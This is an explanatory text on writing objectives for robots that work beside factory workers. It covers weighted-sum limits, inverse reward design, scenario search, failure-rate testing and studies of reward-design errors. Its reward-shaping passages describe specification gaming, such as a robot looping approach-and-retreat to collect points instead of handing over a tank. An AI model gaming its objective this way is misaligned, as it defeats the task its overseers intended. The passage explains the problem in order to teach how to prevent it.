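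The test was a numerical simulation, with no people or physical robot, in which the robot handled three tasks over 20 epochs. The model had 419,904 states. The robot inferred the worker's mood from speed of movement, treating a fast worker as probably both motivated and aggressive. In the one joint task, it encouraged the worker, asked for help and stayed at level 1, then moved to level 3 afterwards. This behaviour looks right, but the distance terms may not be why the robot stayed at level 1, because it had started there and the joint task lasted one epoch, in which case those terms cancel out if k₁ = k₂. The case study reports only one set of weights.

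According to Chen, designers of rewards for human-robot collaboration frequently have to retune the balance between risk and task. The learned term in the ABB arm simulation was meant to reduce this work, and it improved performance at all three weight ratios.

### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot select

Level 1 cannot be reached because of a general limit of weighted sums. A motion is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other motion does better on one feature without doing worse on another. A weighted sum cannot produce some efficient motions, whatever weights the engineer chooses.

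Here is another invented case, with three routes past a worker:

| Route | Seconds taken | Seconds near the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 6 | 4 |
| Middle | 10 | 2 |
| Wide | 12 | 0 |

All three routes are efficient. Suppose the line needs the part within 11 seconds and the worker objects to more than 2 seconds of closeness, so people want the middle route. If the cost is again a × seconds taken + b × seconds near, the middle route beats the close one only if b is greater than 2a, and it beats the wide one only if b is less than a. No weights meet both conditions, so the robot never chooses the middle route. As the engineer raises b, the robot switches directly from the close route to the wide one at b = 1.5a. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, those two routes each cost 12 and the middle one costs 13.

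On a graph of time against closeness, the middle route lies beyond the straight line that joins the other two. The trade-off curve is non-convex because it bulges outwards there, and no choice of weights in a weighted sum will select a point on the bulge. Optimisation researchers have studied this problem for decades. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is an early reference.

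Weighted sums can also miss efficient routes in simple robot planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) computed routes around two fixed obstacles, trading off route length against closeness to the obstacles. A weighted sum could produce only a small subset of the efficient routes, and tuning the weights more finely would not have added the rest. Such gaps can appear when a robot can get around an obstacle in different ways, such as when an arm can pass either in front of a worker or behind.

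Wilde and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a weighted maximum, which scores each route by its largest weighted feature. With a weight of 1 on time and 5 on closeness, the close route scores 20, the middle one 10 and the wide one 12, so the robot takes the middle route because it has the lowest score. Every efficient route has the lowest score under some choice of weights, and the engineer has no more weights to set than with the sum.

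One drawback is that only the largest item counts, so the middle route would still score 10 if it came near the worker for 1 second instead of 2. Wilde and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the ordinary sum to break ties.

The other drawback of a weighted maximum is computing time. When a planner searches a network of points, minimising a weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Minimising a weighted sum is much easier. Planners that work in continuous space don't face this extra difficulty.

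*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that reduces the computing time for the weighted maximum. It repeatedly cuts a stretch out of a route and reconnects the ends using a weighted sum with different weights. This works because a short stretch often has a convex trade-off curve even if the whole route doesn't. In simulations, the search was 10 to 100 times faster than existing planners for the weighted maximum and found routes of comparable quality.

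They also prove a limit on how much an engineer can lose by keeping the sum. With n features and the same weights, the route chosen by the sum has a weighted maximum at most n times that of the best route. In the example, a sum with weights of 1 and 5 selects the wide route, which has a weighted maximum of 12. The middle route has a weighted maximum of 10, so the loss is 20%, while the limit for two features is 100%.

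*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner that approximates the whole set of efficient motions in one search. Someone still has to choose one, but this may be easier than setting numerical weights because they can see the motions.

A weighted maximum also fails for the station with three scenarios, because the bench requires b > 3a and the handover requires b < 3a.

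### Wants that no reward per step can express

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step usually depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed with a reward of this form. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

A robot serves a worker at bench 1 and then at bench 2, and each time it can approach from the left or the right. The worker doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side at both benches, so left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. Each step has one reward for left and one for right, which makes four numbers. Left-left and right-right together use each number once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two pairs therefore have the same total,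 so the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, some of the tasks had no fitting reward. But workers don't want random tasks, so an engineer can't use the result to estimate how often the problem will arise. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a fitting reward in each of several environments without any single reward fitting it in all of them, much as each scenario at the invented station has its own suitable weights.

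Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single reward per step can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. An engineer may instead want to rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties, or to maximise speed once closeness to people is below a threshold. Apart from trivial cases, no reward per step can reproduce either ranking.

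Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose one policy brings the arm near the worker for 3 seconds in every cycle, and another does so for 6 seconds in half the cycles and not at all in the rest. A fixed penalty per second gives both policies the same average score, but a worker who finds long spells of closeness much worse than short ones will prefer the first. Squaring the seconds in each cycle before averaging would capture this preference, giving 9 for the first policy and 18 for the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new reward per step can add up to a curved function of the original total, such as its square, on every conceivable trajectory.

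Other requirements concern what the robot could do, rather than what it does. For example, an engineer may want the arm always to be able to retreat, whether or not it ever has to. For a single known layout, the engineer can list the positions from which the arm can't retreat and penalise them. But if someone parks a trolley behind the arm, the list is out of date. Skalse and Abate show that no single ordinary reward function can express this kind of requirement in all environments.

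### What richer formulas restore, and what they cost

These limits apply to a particular kind of formula, and engineers can get round them. The simplest way is to ask for less, for example by deciding that the robot always approaches from the left. Skalse and Abate accept that for any single fixed policy, some reward makes it the best one. The worker can then no longer choose the side, which may matter little. Skalse and Abate consider this solution too weak in general, because software rarely finds the best policy for a robot, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

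The engineer can also put more information into the state. If the state includes the side the robot used last, a penalty for changing sides is an ordinary reward per step. Adding the seconds of closeness so far in the cycle would solve the problem of long spells in the same way. But each added fact multiplies the number of states. Recording the last side used would double the 419,904 states of the 2026 framework, and recording the last ten would raise them to about 430 million. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

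The engineer could also drop the single reward and use a learning method built for several objectives. Some methods rank objectives by priority and others use thresholds, but most handle only one kind of objective. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method for any smooth combination of objectives. They leave open how much worse a robot would behave if the engineer used an ordinary reward as an approximation, which may be more useful for a factory to know.

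Abel and colleagues offer an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of each next state, and nobody has such a model for a station with a person in it.

Like the weighted sum in the coolant-tank handover, a more flexible formula can fit every listed scenario and fail in the next one. At the invented station, let the cost be seconds taken plus 4 × seconds near, with an extra 12 for any motion longer than 8 seconds. This non-linear formula needs no head sensor, and it gives the wanted behaviour in all three scenarios:

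| Scenario | Cost of the wanted motion | Cost of the other motion |
|---|---|---|
| Worker busy at the bench | 6 | 12 |
| Worker waiting for the part | 17 | 21 |
| Worker bent over, head down | 7 | 8 |

Now suppose the worker stays bent over two seconds longer, so waiting takes 9 seconds. Waiting then has a penalty of 21 and passing still has a penalty of 8, so the robot swings the part past the lowered head. The formula with the head sensor would also need a larger weight, with c above 3.8 instead of 1.8.

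## What counts as every important scenario, and how far testing reaches

The non-linear formula at the invented station failed when the worker stayed bent over for two more seconds, because that scenario wasn't on the list. No list can include every scenario, so an engineer must decide which ones are important. One workable definition of importance is how often a scenario occurs multiplied by how much harm follows if the robot behaves badly in it. In the invented numbers below, a harm of 1 means a few lost seconds and 10,000 means a serious injury.

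| Scenario | Times per million cycles | Harm if the robot behaves badly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed fixture holds the part 2 cm higher | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Two people stand at the bench during a shift change | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| The worker reaches under the arm for a dropped part | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| A second worker reaches in from behind | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| A glove covers a sensor while the worker is within reach | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
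| A lamp flickers and the robot pauses | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the factory treats every scenario with a product above 10,000 as important, only the lamp is excluded. The covered sensor occurs a hundred times less often than the dropped part but is just as important. An engineer who watches 10,000 one-minute cycles, about a week of continuous running, will see a worker reach under the arm about five times and will probably never see a glove on a sensor.

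Engineers often have to guess both numbers. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, notes that safety testing often lacks universal rules, so the verdict depends on context. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) reports from an industrial dataset that identical scenarios can lead to different hazards depending on human behaviour. This finding is a good reason to count the worker's behaviour as part of the scenario, although doing so makes the list of scenarios much longer.

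### How conditions multiply

Suppose the engineer describes the station with 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a second worker is present, a part is on the floor, someone has changed the fixture, something covers a sensor, or the shift is changing. These have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take almost two years nonstop, and each added condition would double the time. Many real conditions also have more than two values, such as where a worker is standing.

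Most of these combinations hardly ever happen. If each condition holds in 1% of cycles, independently of the others, 99.9% of cycles have at most two of them. There are only 211 such combinations (one with no condition, 20 with one and 190 with two), and an engineer could test them in an afternoon. But the remaining 0.1% is still about one cycle every 17 hours, spread over more than a million combinations. Conditions also tend to occur together. A shift change brings a second worker to the bench, and that worker may put a pair of gloves on the sensor.

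### The written objective as evidence

An engineer who can't list every scenario can still record which ones they had in mind while writing the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this record by treating the written objective as evidence about the intended one only for the training scenarios, those in which the designer expected the robot to work.

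The method starts from a model of the designer:

P(written objective | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average score, under the intended objective, of the robot's behaviour in the training scenarios when it follows the written objective. β is the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a formula at random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks one that works well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended objective, given the written one.

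For the busy worker at the invented station, each second taken has a weight of 1. The direct path takes 4 seconds, 2 of them near the worker, and the detour takes 6 seconds, none near the worker. The engineer can choose a closeness weight of 0.5, which produces the direct path, or 2, which produces the detour, and writes 2. If the intended weight is also 2, the detour has a penalty of 6 and the direct path has a penalty of 8, and with β = 1 the model gives the engineer an 88% chance of writing 2. If the intended weight is 0.5, the direct path's penalty falls to 5, and the chance of writing 2 falls to 27%. A robot that started by assigning equal probability to both intended weights now assigns 2 a probability of 77%. With β = 5, that probability would be 99%.

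Now a second worker walks in. The training scenario had no second worker, so the robot would have moved the same way in it whatever weight the formula gave to closeness to this person. The written formula in effect sets that weight to zero, but under the model the zero is not evidence about the right weight, so every candidate weight keeps its starting probability. Suppose the candidates are 0, 0.5 and 2, all equally likely. The robot can take a short route of 4 seconds, 2 of them near the second worker, or a long route of 6 seconds, none of them near that worker.

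| Weight on closeness to the second worker | Cost of the short route | Cost of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Average of the three | 5.7 | 6 |
| Worst of the three | 8 | 6 |

A robot that takes the formula literally chooses the short route. A robot that averages the costs over the candidates does the same, because this is the same as using the average weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It finds each route's highest cost under any candidate, then chooses the route where that cost is lowest, which here is the long one.

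"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of each test map. A cautious robot using the method drove into lava less often than one that followed the written objective literally, even when the designer had built no feature for lava. In one version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one classified some squares as grass while the other classified them as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. A glove over one of two sensors at a workstation would create a similar disagreement, and a robot using the same method would avoid motions that only one sensor indicated were safe.

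All the methods did worse when the formula used the output of a classifier, software that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. This was partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A factory camera that sorts everything it sees into "worker", "table" and "part" has the same weakness.

Calculating the probabilities exactly takes a lot of computation, because the software has to work out how the robot would behave under every formula the designer might have written, and each formula requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the probabilities by using a sample of formulas, or by treating the written objective as a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

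The other weakness is excess caution. The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so a robot that had never met a second worker would keep away from one who came to help with a heavy part. The method also needs a candidate close to the intended objective, and it assumes that designers' errors are random, not systematic. The experimenters supplied the written objectives themselves, so the test involved no human designers.

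### One objective per scenario, or one for all

Ratner and colleagues use the same model of the designer to combine rewards that people wrote separately for each environment. For each objective the designer might have intended, the software multiplies the probabilities of the separate rewards. The robot then plans with the probability-weighted average of these objectives rather than the worst case.

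Thirty people recruited online tried the method on a navigation task in five grid worlds. Sixty people tried it on a simulated seven-joint arm in a household scene, where they used sliders to weight the distances to a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone also wrote a single reward for all the environments. The reductions of 51.4% in time and 69.8% in regret are averages over the two tasks, and participants rated writing separate rewards 84.6% higher for ease of use. Participants could see the desired trajectory in both tasks, so neither shows how well people write rewards when they must also decide what the robot should do.

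In further grid-world experiments, the average savings were smaller, at 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The advantage depended on several properties of the environments:

- Features present: separate rewards did better when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally well.
- Number of environments: the saving in time was clear with five environments, but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower throughout.
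- Difficulty of each environment: when only a few settings of the weights produced the wanted path, the reduction in regret was no longer significant.

If the worker's head, the fragile part and the cycle time all matter in every scenario at a station, the station resembles the grid worlds with all five features. Its engineer will probably gain little from writing a separate formula for each scenario.

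Difficult environments took longer but led to lower regret. If few sets of weights produce the desired path, an engineer who finds one is probably close to the intended weights. An engineer can therefore learn much more from some scenarios than from others.

### Choosing the next scenario to test

In the coolant-tank handover, weights of 6 and 12 produced the same motion until a trolley blocked part of the detour. An engineer who suspects that either weight could be right should test the scenario with the trolley next. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have software find such scenarios. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the software uses the model from inverse reward design to calculate how probable each set of intended weights is. For each of many new environments, it then estimates:

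information gain = uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty after the designer's next reward

The software proposes the environment with the largest information gain, the designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. If weights of 6 and 12 are equally likely in the handover, the trolley scenario provides one bit of information, because the designer's response settles which weight is right. A scenario in which both weights send the arm around the worker's head provides no information, however crowded it is.

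He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than either. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a rather empty road with two other cars where the written reward made the car crash.

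In a second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution revised their rewards over four rounds. The researchers' method led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road. The environments that the experts rated worst included some in which the car broke none of these rules but narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations alone would not have found these environments.

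This method also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to plan a motion for every candidate set of weights in every candidate environment. With 500 of each, one round involves 250,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve theirs in large batches because their car was simple and the other cars drove at constant speed, but people at a workbench don't move at constant speed. The software can also propose only scenarios it can generate, so if nobody has put a glove into the simulator, it will never propose a scenario in which a glove covers a sensor.

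### Searching for failures with simulated workers

Other researchers search for bad outcomes directly. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) simulates a cell in which a worker brings workpieces to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes them away. The worker performs six actions in each cycle, each chosen from four (walk, pick up, wait and put down), so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Allowing five values each for walking speed and the two coordinates where the workpiece lands gives 512,000 possible behaviours.

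Some sequences can be ruled out as impossible, such as those where a worker puts down a part without first picking one up. Such checks left 266 sequences. The search simulates the sequences closest to normal work first, since a worker is more likely to make one mistake than four. It then varies the speed and placement in the riskiest sequences to see whether they can cause a dangerous collision.

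The team deliberately built safety flaws into the cell. With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found 34 hazardous behaviours on average, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for the random search, although the behaviours it found were closer to normal work. It probably lost its advantage because it could try only 180 of the 266 sequences before it began varying speed and placement, so a guided search evidently needs enough runs to explore first.

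Huck and colleagues assume that the robot responds in a fixed way to whatever the worker does, as most factory robots do. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) tests a robot that plans. A person attaches labels to objects while a robot arm stamps them, and the arm has to guess which object the person will choose so that it can go to a different one. The paper's search method sorts scenarios by type, for example by how far apart the objects are and how confident the robot is in a wrong guess. For each type, it keeps the scenario in which the team takes longest. Simulating one scenario takes a couple of minutes, so a neural network predicts the outcomes first, and only promising scenarios are fully simulated. After 10,000 simulations, the method had found more varied and more serious failures than random search.

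They recreated four of the failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the arm was nearest to object 2 and predicted that the person would probably choose one of the other two. It moved toward object 2, but so did the person, and the arm had to go all the way back to object 1. In another, the arm predicted the person's choice correctly, but its straight path took it close to the limits of its joints, and it had to stop and replan. The search finds slow work whatever the cause, so an engineer still has to check whether the objective, the optimiser or the sensors were at fault.

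Bhatt and colleagues point out that a study in which people use the robot freely would need a very large number of participants for such rare failures to occur. The recreated scenarios show that the failures can happen, but not how often they would.

More recent work extends the search to other robots and more lifelike behaviour. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a search that arranges obstacles around mobile factory robots. In its L-shaped corridor, the robots reached their goal safely in only 23.1% of tests. All eight survey participants rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), an AI model that handles images and text invents tasks and walking routes for the simulated people, using the results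 of earlier runs to make new scenarios more varied. Neither paper tests a robot arm beside a worker.

Two 2026 papers on robots that handle objects around people sort failures by the person's role. In *HABIT*, which presents a training dataset, collisions were the main failure when the person and robot worked in parallel. In joint tasks, the most common failure was that the robot started its next step before the person had finished. *HRIBench*, a benchmark, includes a person who intrudes on the robot's task, and robots frequently carried on with their original plan, sometimes dangerously close to the person. The robots in *HABIT* learned from demonstrations rather than a written formula, so their failures suggest which scenarios to test, such as the second worker who reaches in from behind, but not how often written formulas fail.

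### How many failure-free hours are enough

A search can show that a failure exists, but Huck and colleagues stress that their search cannot guarantee safety. To estimate how often a robot fails, an engineer has to run it under ordinary conditions and count the failures.

Suppose the robot fails in a cycle with probability p, independently of the other cycles. The chance of n cycles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such cycles, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance would be only 5%:

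(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n cycles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. After 300 such cycles, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about 1% of cycles. To claim fewer than one failure per million cycles, the engineer needs 3 million cycles without a failure. At a minute per cycle, this takes 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of running day and night. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the testing time to about 79,000 hours.

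One failure per million cycles isn't an especially strict target. A station that runs day and night would fail about once every two years, and a company with 100 such stations would have a failure about once a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, because a late handover and a broken wrist each count as one.

The calculation also assumes that future cycles will resemble the test cycles. A year of testing with one careful worker gives little evidence of how the robot will perform with a less careful successor. The count of test cycles must restart after a change to any weight in the formula, and it may have to restart after a change to the production line.

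Even a perfect record leaves rare scenarios almost untested. In the table at the start, a glove covers a sensor in 5 of every million cycles, or about 15 times in 3 million. With no failure in those 15 trials, the upper bound on the robot's failure rate when a glove covers the sensor is still 18%, even after 5.7 years without a failure of any kind.

Staging the scenario is much quicker. An engineer who puts a glove on the sensor 300 times, with a dummy in the worker's place, can lower the bound for that scenario to 1% in about five hours. But this works only for scenarios somebody has thought of.

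### What simulation adds, and where simulated workers fall short

Simulation lets an engineer test dangerous scenarios without a dummy, and test far more of them. A thousand simulated copies of the station, each running at normal speed, complete 3 million cycles in 50 hours. The search by Bhatt and colleagues also exposed bugs in their software. For example, because of small errors in the computer model of the arm, the simulated arm couldn't reach some positions that the real arm could. The team corrected the model.

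However, the 3/n bound then applies to the simulated station, and the real one may fail more often. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated scenes of physical contact between people and robots from written descriptions and trained robots in them. The robots completed about 90% of tasks in simulation and about 80% in real trials, so the failure rate roughly doubled. These were not factory tasks, but a simulator that is wrong by a factor of two at a failure rate of 10% can't support a claim of one in a million. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system that generates industrial robot scenes, reports that nobody has exhaustively tested whether performance across such variations predicts real-world performance. It also warns that repeatedly revising the scenes may favour layouts that are easy to check and so make the scenes less varied.

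The simulated worker is usually the crudest part of a simulation. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) represented the worker with a humanoid robot on a wheeled base because the simulator had no model of a person. The worker in Huck and colleagues' cell can walk too fast or skip a step but never strays from the usual path, so the simulation can't reveal a hazard that depends on a detour.

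Researchers can widen the range of simulated human behaviour. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a search in which the simulated person's actions range from optimal to completely random. Random movement covers many mistakes, but real mistakes have patterns. A tired worker takes the same shortcut every time, and a worker who drops a part looks at the floor instead of the arm. An engineer can correct the model of the arm by measuring it, but correcting the model of the worker requires observing many people over many shifts, including the rare moments that the simulation was supposed to supply.

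## How often engineers, workers and language models write the wrong objective

An engineer who has chosen good test scenarios can still write a formula that doesn't capture what they want. Researchers have counted how often reinforcement-learning experts, people without AI training and language models make this mistake. The counts come from grid worlds, simulators and online questionnaires, not factories, so they are better evidence of which mistakes to expect than of how often a factory engineer will make them.

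### Extra rewards that speed up learning

Suppose a robot learns the coolant-tank handover by trial and error, and the engineer gives it 10 points when the worker has the tank and nothing before that. This reward fits the task, but it is sparse. A robot that starts with random movements may never complete a handover, and so never get a point to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. It is the counterpart of the cost shaping that designers use to steer a search.

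Suppose the engineer adds 1 point each time the gripper approaches the worker's hand. An episode, meaning one run of the task, ends when the robot hands over the tank or after 200 steps. Approaching and handing over take one step each, so a prompt handover earns 1 + 10 = 11 points. A robot that approaches and retreats every two steps earns 100, so a robot that can't keep track of time scores best by never handing over the tank. A robot that can would earn 110 points by retreating 99 times and handing over the tank at the last step.

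This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the written objective while failing the task it stands for. Raising the reward for the handover to 200 points fixes the problem in a 200-step episode, but in a 500-step episode the loop earns 250 points, so the robot goes back to it.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of shaping that cannot create such a loop. The engineer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, and rewards the change in potential:

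shaped reward = original reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step the robot waits for it. Let Φ be 1 when the gripper is next to the hand and 0 everywhere else, including after the handover, and let γ be 1. The robot now gains 1 point for approaching and loses 1 point for retreating, so the loop earns nothing. A prompt handover earns 1 point for the approach and 10 − 1 = 9 for letting go of the tank, for the original total of 10.

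Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write out the proof for episodes without an end. Along any trajectory, the sum contains the potential of each state twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, both with the same discount. Everything cancels except the starting state:

shaped total = original total − Φ(starting state)

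All trajectories from the same starting state lose the same amount, so shaping cannot change their order. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that this guarantee fails if the starting states differ. An engineer who uses a shaped reward to compare a run that began beside the worker with one that began at the container can rank them in the wrong order.

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward, including its faults. If the 10 points don't depend on a gentle release, no choice of Φ will make the robot let go gently. The method also helps only if the engineer realises that a bonus should be potential-based, and they may miss this because a point for approaching the hand looks harmless.

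### What 30 experts wrote for a small grid world

Practitioners mostly try a reward, watch what the robot learns and change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way. It cites *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2023), a survey of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, which found that every publication it examined reported the same practice.

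To observe how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train a simulated creature that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward, which was only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

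A simple reward was correct, giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

The researchers then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and compared its results with those of the best behaviour under a simple, correct reward. Because this comparison doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, any failure must come from the objective. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards correctly encoded the task, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Many of the rewards that failed in the harder layout would have passed a test in the easier one.

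The participants were experts in a loose sense. Most were doctoral students, 7 of the 30 were advanced undergraduates, and all had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. An engineer with weeks to work and colleagues to check the result should do better. But a handover involves many more than four numbers, and the engineer has no official measure of success to copy. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid and had so much trouble that the researchers reduced it to 4 × 4. On the larger grid, 4 of 12 rewards were fully valid, compared with 10 of 18 on the smaller one.

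### Judging single steps when the algorithm adds them up

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said while they worked, and found one main cause of the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good it is to be in them and then turned the ranking into numbers. One of them reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst:

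| State of the creature | Simple correct reward | This participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

A learning algorithm maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole episode, so the creature does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. It collects 0.3 on most steps there. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps away, and the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is then 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the creature becomes thirsty, it can't eat, and it loses a point for every step of the walk back.

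The handover loop comes from the same mistake. The engineer gives the robot a point for approaching the hand because that is a good step, but doesn't consider how many times the robot can earn that point in an episode. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up, and mentioning it did not always prevent the mistake. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the creature collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and in the harder layouts the creature earned the most reward by staying in it.

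"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that designers' errors are random, which doesn't fit an error that is so common and always goes in the same direction. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the method, but they recommend adding people's systematic errors to its model of the designer.

### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the robot learns well may end up with one that suits only the algorithm and settings used during the adjustment. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The discount factor alone can decide whether the shaped handover reward works:

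| Discount factor | Prompt handover | Approach-and-retreat loop | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | about 5.3 | hands over the tank |
| 0.99 | 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 | about 43.5 | loops |

An engineer who tests with a discount factor of 0.9 will see nothing wrong. If a colleague later raises the factor to 0.99 so that the robot plans further ahead, the handovers stop, even though nobody has changed the reward.

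In the creature's world, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different settings of one learning algorithm and ranked the rewards under each setting by how long the creature stayed fed. The rankings hardly agreed. The correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward, the creature spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes under one algorithm and 107 under another.

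Of the 30 participants, 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. The researchers classed 15 of these 22 (68%) as having overfitted, because a reward the participant had tried and dropped beat the submitted one by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. The margin was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. The 68% therefore includes some fairly small losses and is weaker evidence of trouble than the 53%.

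Booth and colleagues advise practitioners to define two reward functions, one to specify the task and one to help the algorithm learn. A factory could then judge the robot by the first and let engineers change the second as often as they like.

### People without AI training

Factory workers are not reinforcement-learning experts, so they might do much worse with numerical rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the robot finishes. Most of the participants, who were recruited online, had never taken an AI course.

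In the main test, 15 people watched videos of three tasks: a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that must carry a passenger and charge its battery. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that should reproduce the behaviour. They wrote the goal by choosing from a list of six or seven facts, and the reward by filling in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. A separate group of 15 chose which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. Two smaller follow-ups repeated the writing test with changes.

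| Test | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, three tasks | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Choosing the matching video | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The goals did so badly in the main test because people described the whole procedure instead of how it should end. They listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, so the goal was impossible to reach. Clearer videos removed most of these errors. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can specify rewards about as well as goals, but people preferred goals. In the main test, 87% found goals easier to specify, and specifying one took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward.

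These results are evidence that ordinary people can express what they want in numbers, but even in the follow-ups about a third of the rewards were wrong. The tasks were also much easier than writing an objective for a workstation. Participants saw the behaviour their reward had to produce, the interface listed every relevant fact, and nothing happened by chance. A reward counted as correct if it reproduced one behaviour in one scene, whereas the experts' rewards had to work for every placement of the food and water. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

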